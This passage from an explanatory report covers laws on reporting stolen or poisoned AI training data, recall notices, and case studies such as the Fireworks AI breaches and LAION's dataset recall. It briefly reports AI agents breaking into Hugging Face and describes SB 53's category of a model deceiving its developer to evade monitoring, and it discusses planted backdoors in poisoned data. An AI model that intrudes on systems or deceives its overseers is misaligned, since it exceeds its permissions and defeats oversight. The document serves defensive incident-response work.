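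The Act sets no number of days here, but the voluntary Code of Practice does. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines apply if the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to the incident, and they run from when it becomes aware of the model's involvement. An update is due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

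The Code's example of a serious breach is the "exfiltration" of model weights, which it defines as access to, or transfer of, the weights "or associated assets". It doesn't define associated assets. A cautious lawyer might include the training data, but the deadline still applies only if the developer's model is involved, which it isn't when a person copies a dataset with a stolen password.

Elsewhere, the Code requires developers to check training data for signs of tampering, as a protection against insiders, but it doesn't require them to report what they find. The closest requirement applies only when developers have a serious incident to report. Their report must then include relevant patterns, such as data on near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. The AI Office might still learn of a bad case of tampering indirectly, because developers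 must reassess their safety framework if they have reason to doubt that it is adequate.

Lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is less sure that OpenAI had to file. If specialists can't agree about a widely reported intrusion, a developer with 1,900 flipped ratings will easily persuade itself that it has no duty to report. The Commission can also make its own inquiries. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

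### Other EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most likely to apply when someone copies training data. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Copying a patient's diagnosis from a fine-tuning conversation therefore counts as a breach, and so does changing it. A company that holds the data for someone else, such as a fine-tuning service, must tell its customer, who then notifies the authority.

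The 72 hours start when the company becomes aware of the breach. European regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. This leaves time for a short investigation, but the company must begin it promptly and can't leave an alert unread for a week.

The deadline is still 72 hours, but the Commission has proposed extending it to 96, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*. Companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to put people at high risk, and would do so through a single reporting portal, as Conventus Law explains. This proposal is separate from the AI amendments that became law in July. In October, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step was negotiation with the European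 Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, applies to listed sectors such as energy, health care and cloud computing, but AI development isn't one of them. Covered companies must report incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. More detailed rules set a lower threshold for cloud providers, which must report any suspected malicious act that compromises the integrity of data connected with the service and any incident that could let someone steal trade secrets. A developer that rents storage may therefore have no duty to report an alteration, while its cloud provider does. It is less clear whether selling access to a model over the internet makes the developer a cloud provider too.

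The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices on the EU market, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. An incident is severe if it could weaken a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or could introduce malicious code into the product or a user's systems. The Act's introductory text also counts attacks on the manufacturer's development process that could increase the risk to users. If somebody poisoned a downloadable coding agent's training data so that a trigger made the agent run an attacker's script, there would be a good argument for reporting it within 24 hours, even if nobody had been harmed yet. The argument is much weaker for tampered ratings that only make a chatbot's answers worse, and the Act generally excludes software that customers use purely as an online service.

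### The United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as through help with a biological weapon.
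3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

None of these categories mentions training data. A lawyer could argue that poisoning the data modifies the weights, since the developer's own training program makes the changes the attacker wanted. Even if a court accepted this argument, the first category would still require a death or injury. The fourth doesn't require harm, but it would cover poisoning only if the poisoned model deceived its developer.

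New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has happened, a shorter deadline than California's. The legislature amended the act to follow California's law closely, so it has much the same gap. Neither law would apply to a company that makes an ordinary customer-service model.

Every US state has a law on personal data breaches. These laws usually protect only listed details, such as a name together with a social security number or medical information. California's law applies when an unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted details, or the company reasonably believes so. New York's also covers access without copying. Both give the company 30 days from discovery to tell the people concerned. Changing a record without seeing or copying it is unlikely to trigger either law.

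Securities law reaches further than the AI statutes because it covers unauthorised changes to training data even if the data contains no personal details and has harmed nobody. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or any information in them. Only listed companies must report, and only if the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must report to the SEC within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it can't unreasonably delay that decision.

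A federal duty for critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents is still pending. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the final rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) had been under White House review since 1 October. CISA had already missed an October 2025 deadline. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA, but other organisations may do so voluntarily.

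### The UK and China

The UK has no AI statute that requires companies to report incidents, and DSIT's code of practice is voluntary. Companies must still follow UK data protection law, which has the same 72-hour reporting deadline as the EU's, and the NIS Regulations 2018 if they run essential services or certain digital ones. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, provides for a first notice within 24 hours and extends the NIS rules to data centres and managed service providers. Companies in those sectors should check which provisions are in force.

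China has the shortest deadlines. Its national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025 and cover almost anyone who runs a network in the country. Most operators have four hours to report an incident graded "relatively major" or worse, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident reaches that grade if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators must also file a summary report within 30 days after they finish dealing with the incident.

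Two other Chinese laws have no such thresholds. The Personal Information Protection Law requires immediate action and notice when personal information has been, or may have been, leaked, altered or lost. The Data Security Law requires companies to report data security incidents promptly, whether or not they involve personal data. As written, this is the broadest duty in the table, but its scope in practice depends on the more detailed rules that reports must follow and the authorities that apply them.

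China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has also published an emergency response guide for generative AI services. It helps providers classify incidents and plan their response, but it is guidance and doesn't replace the legal deadlines. China's rules for generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content in its service to stop the content, correct the model through further training or other means, and report it. Altered training data could therefore lead to a report if it causes the model to produce illegal content, even if nobody knows about the alteration.

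### Records the law requires

The legal duties to keep records cover far less than a responder needs.

| Law | What the company must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | The facts, effects and remedy of every personal data breach, including those it didn't report | No fixed period |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Documentation of access to sensitive personal data used to detect or correct bias | No fixed period |
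| AI Act, general-purpose models | The type and origin of training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it | Kept up to date |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Automatic logs of the system's operation, and technical documentation | At least six months for logs, ten years for documentation |
| Code of Practice | Information gathered about serious incidents | At least five years |
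| SB 53 | Full versions of safety documents that the developer published with redactions | Five years |
| New York breach law | Written reasons for not giving notice of certain accidental disclosures | At least five years |
| CIRCIA (as proposed) | Data and records about a reported incident | Two years |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network logs | At least six months |

Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added, comes closest to requiring a read log for training data, but it covers only one narrow use. None of these laws explicitly requires a signed manifest or a data-order record. A company that kept only what the table lists might know where its ratings came from but be unable to tell which training runs had used ratings-0412.

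The Code of Practice gives a good reason for doing more when it warns that information leading up to an incident may have been "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer becomes aware of it. The AI Office can also order companies under its supervision to keep any data and documents it considers necessary. After such an order, the log custodian has to suspend the usual deletion schedule.

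### Three cases

**Someone copies personal data from a fine-tuning set.** Suppose a stranger copied the conversations of 40,000 patients in France and California, including names and diagnoses, from the medical chatbot's open bucket. Responders confirm this from the read log at 10:00 on Tuesday 10 November.

| Duty | The clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: French authority | 10:00 on 10 November, with confirmation | 10:00 on 13 November |
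| GDPR: patients in France | The same moment | Without undue delay, since stolen health details are a high risk |
| California: patients | Discovery, on 10 November | 10 December |
| California: attorney general, if over 500 residents | The day the company notifies patients | 15 days later |
| SEC, if the company is listed | The day it decides that the theft is material, say 12 November | 18 November |

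The AI Act probably adds no reporting duty for the chatbot company, because its AI system didn't malfunction. If the stranger was another developer's AI agent, that developer might have to report the break-in under Article 55, and within five days if it had signed the Code.

Without a read log, the company would know only that the data was exposed. California's test is whether the company reasonably believes that someone acquired the details, and it would have almost no evidence for deciding that. European regulators would probably expect a notice anyway, because the data is so sensitive.

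**Someone alters web text that no model has used yet.** Suppose a developer's script downloads the false weedkiller claims that a stranger added to the lapsed gardening site, and the developer finds them before training starts. The developer's security has not been breached, no personal data is involved and no model has misbehaved, so none of the EU, UK or US duties in the table is likely to apply. China's Data Security Law might apply to a developer in China, but this is doubtful because the stranger was entitled to edit the site.

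Reporting duties change only a little if an intruder makes the same edit inside the developer's own storage. The cloud provider may have to report under NIS2, within 24 hours of becoming aware that the incident is significant. A listed developer would have to consider whether the incident would matter to investors, which it probably wouldn't if the developer had removed the text before training. An unlisted developer outside the covered sectors would still not have to report in Europe or the United States.

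**A released model turns out to have trained on altered data.** Suppose responders confirm on 10 July that support-5.1 trained on the 1,900 flipped ratings, and that the only known effect is worse answers about deliveries. That isn't a serious incident under the AI Act, and the model is far too small to be covered by SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The intruder also downloaded the ratings file, but the GDPR applies only if the file contains personal data. If the company is listed and the model is its main product, it may have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the problem is material.

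Harm caused by the alteration can trigger further reporting duties. If a bank used a model trained on the altered ratings to assess loan applications, and the model illegally disadvantaged one ethnic group, the bank's system would be high-risk and the infringement would be a serious incident. From December 2027, the system's provider would have to report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the alteration had instead planted a backdoor that runs scripts in downloadable software, the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting period would probably start when the company became aware of the backdoor.

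In the EU, the UK and the United States, a privately held AI developer outside the covered sectors often has no duty to tell any authority when it discovers that someone deliberately altered its training data, unless the data is personal or harm follows. For example, a developer may have to report within three days that someone copied one patient's conversation, but may not have to report that someone planted 250 poisoned documents in a dataset that dozens of developers use.

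### Should there be a duty to report altered training data?

Most of the argument so far has been about reporting cyber incidents in general, but it carries over fairly well to incidents involving training data. US officials argue that reporting gives others early warning. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection". CISA uses reports to connect events that would otherwise look separate and to warn likely targets.

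The case for mandatory reporting is strongest when developers share a data supplier. Suppose 40 developers use the same poisoned dataset, and each has a 90% chance of failing to notice within a month. If any developer that notices must report it, and the authority warns the rest, the chance that all 40 remain unaware is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. The real figure would be higher because developers who use similar filters tend to miss the same things, but each developer would still be much less likely to remain unaware than it would be on its own.

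Companies and their lawyers mostly object to the burden of reporting. According to Mascellino, many commenters on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope, less burden and closer alignment with other federal rules. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at a utility can require reports to several US agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. In Europe, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) doubts that a single reporting portal would help much, because some of the parallel duties fall outside it, and warns that one notice can lead regulators in several countries to open proceedings on the same facts. A separate duty for training data would add more reports, often written by the same people who are trying to stop the incident.

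Another objection is that a reporting duty would produce too many false alarms. Industry groups have criticised the AI Act's definition of a serious incident as too vague to base a reporting process on, according to DLA Piper (2025), and "altered training data" could be even vaguer. If 40 developers each found five unexplained hash mismatches a week and reported every one, the authority would receive more than 10,000 reports a year, nearly all of them about failed downloads and carelessly written scripts. The concern isn't limited to companies that would rather not report, since Europe's data protection authorities have supported raising the threshold for breach notices, according to Bright Defense.

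Reports can also help attackers. In May 2025, five US banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw its disclosure rule, partly because criminals had used it to pressure victims. From a public report of poisoning, the attacker could learn that the developer had noticed, and other attackers could learn which datasets were easy to alter. However, this is mainly an objection to publishing reports. CISA can protect voluntary reports from disclosure, and California exempts reports under SB 53 from its public records law.

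There is a good case for requiring developers to report, in confidence, confirmed and unapproved changes to data that other developers also use. The case for requiring a report of every alteration is weak. A report with the file hashes, the source and the dates would let other developers search their manifests within hours. The reporting form would need a category for changes at an outside source, since the expired gardening domain doesn't fit well into the categories on CISA's new form (malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats). The duty would not cover ratings that only one company uses, because other developers could do little with the warning.

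## Telling suppliers, customers and other developers

Developers and suppliers copy datasets freely, so when someone finds an altered file, others usually have it too. A developer with no legal duty to report the alteration may still be the only one who knows that others are using bad data. Suppliers, customers and other developers each need different information.

| Who | What they have | What they need to know |
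|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | The original, and a list of other customers who received it | The altered file's hash, to tell whether the change came before or after delivery |
| Cloud host | Access logs, old file versions and bills | The time window, so that it can save those records before they expire |
| Customer who uploaded fine-tuning data | The original upload, and perhaps a model trained on it | Whether anyone read or changed the upload |
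| Developer who downloaded a public dataset | A copy that the publisher can't reach | The dataset's version and the hashes of the bad files |
| User of a model built on the data | The model, or only access to it | Which model versions are affected, what may go wrong and what to use instead |

File hashes don't help most model users. In the running example, the bank that fine-tuned support-5.1 never had ratings-0412, so it has no copy to check. The bank could act on a message saying that support-5.1 may give worse answers and that support-5 is available in the meantime.

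The publisher of an open dataset often can't contact its users, because anyone can download the files without giving a name. Hugging Face lets publishers ask for a username and email address before a download, which gives them a mailing list for a recall. Asking for these details puts off some users, and the list misses anyone who got the data from a colleague.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

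The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 show how slowly a warning can pass from one company to the next. Fireworks runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and sells tools for training. In the first intrusion, someone used Fireworks' internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. In the second, an intruder attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload on those machines.

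Two of the customers were Uber and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. The dates below come mainly from Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) and Greig.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its credentials |
| 9 October | Fireworks tells Uber that an intruder used them to enter Uber's account |
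| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruder accessed personal information |
| 23–24 October | An intruder attacks the cloud provider and reaches Fireworks' development machines |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that someone accessed a small dataset, which Notion describes as synthetic test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and has all its data there deleted |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved |
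| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data it was |
| 9 November | Notion writes to affected customers; Fireworks publishes an update and notifies its own |
| 10 November | Date on Uber's notice to drivers |

Uber's notice to its drivers was dated 35 days after Fireworks found the intrusion. Fireworks took three of those days, Uber's investigation took four, and the other 28 passed between Uber's confirmation and the date on the notice. For Notion, the main delay came before Fireworks confirmed the data. If the intruder took Notion's data on 24 October, as the order of events suggests, nine days passed before Notion heard anything, and another four before it heard that real customers might be affected. Notion wrote to its customers the day after Fireworks confirmed the data.

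Uber couldn't have noticed the theft by itself. It had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its Fireworks environment, but the intruder used Fireworks' own credentials and "no alerts were triggered", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026).

Notion found during its investigation that Fireworks had kept data from the services Notion used. Notion had thought Fireworks held no such data, and KIberblick reports that Fireworks had promised in its contract not to retain any. The intruder got transcripts of conversations with Notion's AI, most of them with no label showing who wrote them. Notion said that less than 1% of workspaces were affected.

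Notion wrote to workspace owners, but the warning still had to reach other members. Users on the site Hacker News complained that ordinary members got no automatic message. Notion did give owners information that was much more useful than a general warning to be careful. It listed the affected members and the number of entries for each. Owners who had verified their company's web domain could also download the transcripts, with likely passwords and keys marked.

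### Whether the stolen data was training data

Datasets were among the material taken. Fireworks' update of 9 November listed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. Reports differ on which intruder took the datasets. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) attributes the theft to the early October intrusion, while KIberblick attributes it to the second. The difference would matter to a customer who uploaded data to fine-tune a model on 15 October, because Fireworks didn't yet have that data when it discovered the first intrusion.

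The reports don't establish that anyone had used Uber's or Notion's main datasets for training. According to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), Uber's dataset contained images of driving licences and was in cloud storage that Uber had set up for the supplier's work. That work could have been training, testing or simply reading the licences. Notion used Fireworks to classify its customers' conversations and to run open-weight models. The clearest link to training is a smaller dataset that Notion's customers had volunteered for training experiments, which KIberblick lists among the affected material.

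Fireworks also found no impact on its Training SDK, the product customers use to train models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). That is reassuring, but it is the company's own finding, and the reports cover access and theft without establishing whether the intruders changed anything. A customer with hashes of the files it uploaded could check in a few minutes whether its own data had been altered.

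### The breach at Mercor

Mercor's case is much closer to theft of training data in the strict sense. The company, valued at $10 billion, supplies training data to AI developers. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reported in April that Mercor had confirmed an attack that exposed data it was collecting for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program use models from many companies.

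"Exposed" can mean anything from reachable to stolen, so each of these customers would need to know which of its projects the intruder had opened and whether any file had changed since delivery. Theft alone can be serious, because a rival could learn which abilities a developer is working on from the tasks it commissions and the instructions for grading the answers, without seeing a model.

A supplier with competing customers also can't send them all the same detailed notice, because a list of affected files might reveal one customer's projects to another. It can send each customer the hashes for only that customer's files, and tell all of them the time window and how the intruder got in. This is easy if the supplier keeps a separate manifest for each customer, but very slow otherwise.

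### How LAION recalled a dataset

Links to illegal images, not an intrusion, led to the best-known recall of a training dataset. LAION-5B, published by the German non-profit LAION, listed the web addresses of more than five billion images, with captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION took the dataset down and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, at the end of August 2024, with 2,236 suspect links removed.

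LAION took about eight months to remove roughly one link in every 2.5 million. Finding the links was harder than removing them. Child-protection organisations supplied hashes of known images and lists of known addresses, so nobody had to look through billions of pictures.

LAION couldn't delete the copies that other people had downloaded. It suggested that they compare their copy with the new list and delete any links missing from the new list. A list of only the 2,236 links to illegal images would have helped people find those images. LAION had also removed millions of harmless links, which hid the illegal ones.

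The recall didn't cover models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it the week the cleaned dataset came out. Copies were still in circulation after the removal, which Runway described as routine retirement of old research models.

Unlike other recalls, a recall after an intrusion should ask people who hold altered ratings to lock their copies away as evidence. Keeping images of child abuse is a crime in most countries, so the notice needs an exception for illegal content, agreed with the police or a lawyer.

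### What a useful notice contains

A recipient needs enough detail to answer the question "Do I have this?" without phoning anyone. That means the dataset's name and version, the hashes of the affected files, the time window, whether somebody read the data or altered it, how sure the sender is, what to do now, and when the next update will come. Here is a sample from the publisher of an invented dataset:

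> **Notice 1: helpdesk-dialogues, version 4.2. Sent 10 September, 09:00 UTC**
>
> Between 3 September, 21:10 and 9 September, 08:00 (UTC), the public copy of the file part-0187 contained 250 dialogues that someone had added without permission. The version number did not change. The altered file's SHA-256 hash is 7be1… and the clean file's is c402… The attached list has a hash for each of the 12,000 dialogues uploaded by the same account. The publisher is highly confident in its findings about this file. It has checked 310 of the other 399 files against its signed manifest and found no changes, but has not yet checked the remaining 89. It keeps no read log, so it can't tell whether the intruder also copied unpublished files. The publisher asks recipients to start no new training on version 4.2, search their manifests for the altered file's hash, and keep their copy of the file as evidence.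 Version 4.3 will appear on the usual page with the usual signature. The publisher will send its next update on 12 September at 16:00 UTC, even if there is nothing new.

Two different files have carried the same version number, so developers need the hashes to distinguish them. A developer hashes its own copy of part-0187 and compares the result with both values in the notice. If the result matches the altered file's hash, the developer has the extra dialogues. If it matches the clean file's hash, that file is fine. If it matches neither, something else has changed the file, most likely the developer's own formatting script, and the developer has to look for the individual dialogues.

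The attached list of hashes is for that purpose. Hashes of single dialogues still match if someone splits or merges the files, but not if they edit the text. The publisher should therefore explain how it prepared the text before hashing (for example, by converting it to lower case and removing extra spaces) so that recipients can do the same. At 32 bytes each, 12,000 hashes take up 384 kilobytes, which fits in an email.

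Developers who have the hashes can run this check privately, without sending the supplier a list of the data they used. Many wouldn't send such a list because they keep their training data secret.

The publisher lists all 12,000 dialogues from the account, although it has identified only 250 as malicious. If it listed only those 250, the attacker could compare the list with the originals and learn which malicious dialogues the publisher had missed. With the longer list, recipients lose some good data, but the attacker learns much less. LAION's list had a similar effect.

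Someone could also forge a recall notice to persuade developers to throw away good data, or to download a "corrected" version with a backdoor in it. The publisher should sign each notice with the key it uses for its manifests, and recipients should ignore any download link in the message.

### Contract terms that make notice possible

This works only if the supplier is obliged to notify the developer of an incident and still has its logs when it does. A developer can include most of these requirements in the contract. The periods below are suggestions.

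| Subject | Suggested term |
|---|---|
| First notice | Within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that someone read or changed the customer's data, even if the supplier can't yet name the files |
| Updates | At least every three days until the supplier has established the extent, with corrections marked and dated |
| Manifests | A signed manifest with every delivery, which both sides keep |
| Logs | Within two days of a request, every read and write of the customer's data, including those by the supplier's own accounts |
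| Evidence | No deletion of affected data, logs or machines until the supplier has made a hashed copy and the customer has agreed |
| Retention | A right to inspect what the supplier actually keeps |
| Subcontractors | The same terms for any cloud host or other company that handles the data |
| Sharing | Permission to pass hashes and dates to other affected developers, whatever the confidentiality clause covers |

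The deadline for the first notice should be short because the delays add up. In Notion's case, a warning might have to go from the cloud provider to Fireworks, then to Notion, to the workspace owner and finally to a member. If each sender takes 72 hours, the member hears after 12 days, compared with four days if each takes 24 hours.

The logging term has to include the supplier's own accounts because, in the Uber case, a log of customer logins would have missed an intruder who was using the supplier's credentials.

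Deleting data after a breach is a sensible reaction, but it can destroy evidence. Notion had its data at Fireworks deleted the day after the first notice, which prevented any further theft from there. But three days later, Fireworks reported that customer data might be involved, and the deleted files could have shown what the intruder had been able to reach. Fireworks could still identify the data on 8 November, so some copy or record presumably survived. A contract should ensure that evidence is kept, for example by having the supplier cut off access at once, make a sealed copy and then delete the original.

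Suppliers will object to some of this. A small supplier may have nobody on duty at weekends, and raw logs can reveal other customers' business, though the supplier can filter them by customer. A startup buying from a large cloud provider will usually have to accept the standard contract, but it doesn't need anyone's consent to hash its own files before uploading them.

Customers can also unintentionally discourage suppliers from reporting breaches promptly. After a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed how people used OpenAI's website, OpenAI notified the people affected, stopped using Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for suppliers. Uber and Notion cut their connections to Fireworks. Each decision was reasonable, but a supplier that expects to lose its customers has a reason to investigate for another week before telling them. A fair contract would set heavier penalties for late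 notice than for the breach itself.

### Voluntary channels

Contracts bind only the companies that signed them, but a developer that finds poisoned pages in a public dataset may also want to warn competitors it has never dealt with. It can do this in a few places.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, opened an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Anyone can report an attack on, or failure of, an AI system, which makes the scheme the most natural route for a small company. MITRE removes identifying details and shares the result with a group of trusted participants. Organisations that submit reports can be considered for membership of that group. Leaving out the dataset's name protects the sender but won't help another developer find the file, so the sender should ask MITRE to keep the name and the hashes in.

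**The Frontier Model Forum** is an industry body for the largest AI developers. In March 2025 it announced that all its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Poisoning of a widely used dataset would count as a threat. One message through the forum could probably reach the developers who control a large share of the affected computing power, but university groups and data suppliers that aren't members might not receive it.

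In the United States, CISA takes voluntary reports through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose January 2025 AI playbook has checklists of what to send. Security teams usually mark reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that runs from red (only the named recipients may see the report) to clear (anyone may). Amber lets recipients pass the information on within their organisation and to clients who need it. Green allows sharing throughout a professional community and is usually better for a list of hashes, since the list helps only those who receive it.

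The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an information-sharing centre for AI, modelled on those banks and hospitals already have. A company should check that such a centre is taking reports before including it in a response plan.

Altered datasets seem to have no register as well established as the CVE system for software, which gives each published flaw a number that scanning tools look for automatically. For now, the most reliable place to warn people about a public dataset is probably its download page. Ideally, the host would also block the bad version so that automated scripts stop with an error.

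### Publishing early or waiting

People can't protect themselves from an incident until somebody tells them about it. If told promptly, a driver whose licence was stolen in early October could have frozen their credit that week, and a developer with a poisoned file could have kept it out of the next training run.

The case for waiting is that early facts are often wrong. If Notion had announced the breach on 2 November, it would have said that the intruder had reached only synthetic test data. More details emerged after its notice of 9 November. Eight days later, Gonzales (2026), in *Notion Breach Fallout*, wrote that Notion had also reported exposed access keys for other companies' services. The number of people known to be affected can also change. On 13 November, Bot Mutiny counted 7,870 Uber drivers from notices in three states, but a Texas filing dated the same day gave 149,346, according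 to Lazzaroni (2026), in *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées*.

Claims of a breach are sometimes false. In June 2026, someone claimed online to be selling a large set of Notion's data. The company investigated with outside help and found that the material was fabricated (Pyykonen, 2026, *Security update (July ‘26)*). A recall based on that claim would have alarmed customers unnecessarily.

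The cost of a false alarm depends on how much work it makes for recipients. Suppose a publisher warns 40 developers and each spends four hours searching its data, at $100 an hour, for a total of $16,000. Suppose also that, if the alarm is real, a week's delay in sending it would let one developer waste $500,000 on a training run. The early warning is then worth sending if the chance that it is real exceeds 3.2%. If the notice includes hashes and the search takes ten minutes, a false alarm costs about $670 and the threshold falls to roughly 0.13%. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the fact that developers who receive a false alarm every week will stop looking. Still, a publisher that can supply hashes has little reason to wait until it is certain.

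A notice can also tip off the intruder, so the publisher should save its logs and close the intruder's way in before notifying anyone. These steps should take hours, not weeks. Writing privately to known recipients of the data first helps, although a message to several thousand people won't stay private for long.

The sender can issue notices in stages. In the first, which can go out within a day, the sender asks recipients only to pause new training on a named version of the data. The second adds hashes, and in a later notice the sender explains the cause, once doing so no longer helps an intruder. Each notice needs a date and a number, and the sender should keep old notices online with corrections marked, as Hugging Face did with its account of the July intrusion.

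Staged notices work less well for people who read only the first one. Notion told customers that anyone who hadn't heard from it was unaffected and didn't need to do anything "right now". A reader could easily miss those last two words and never check again. It is safer to write "not known to be affected as of 9 November" and give the date of the next update. The sender should phone the few recipients who could do the most harm with bad data, such as a developer about to start a large training run, to make sure they have seen the correction.
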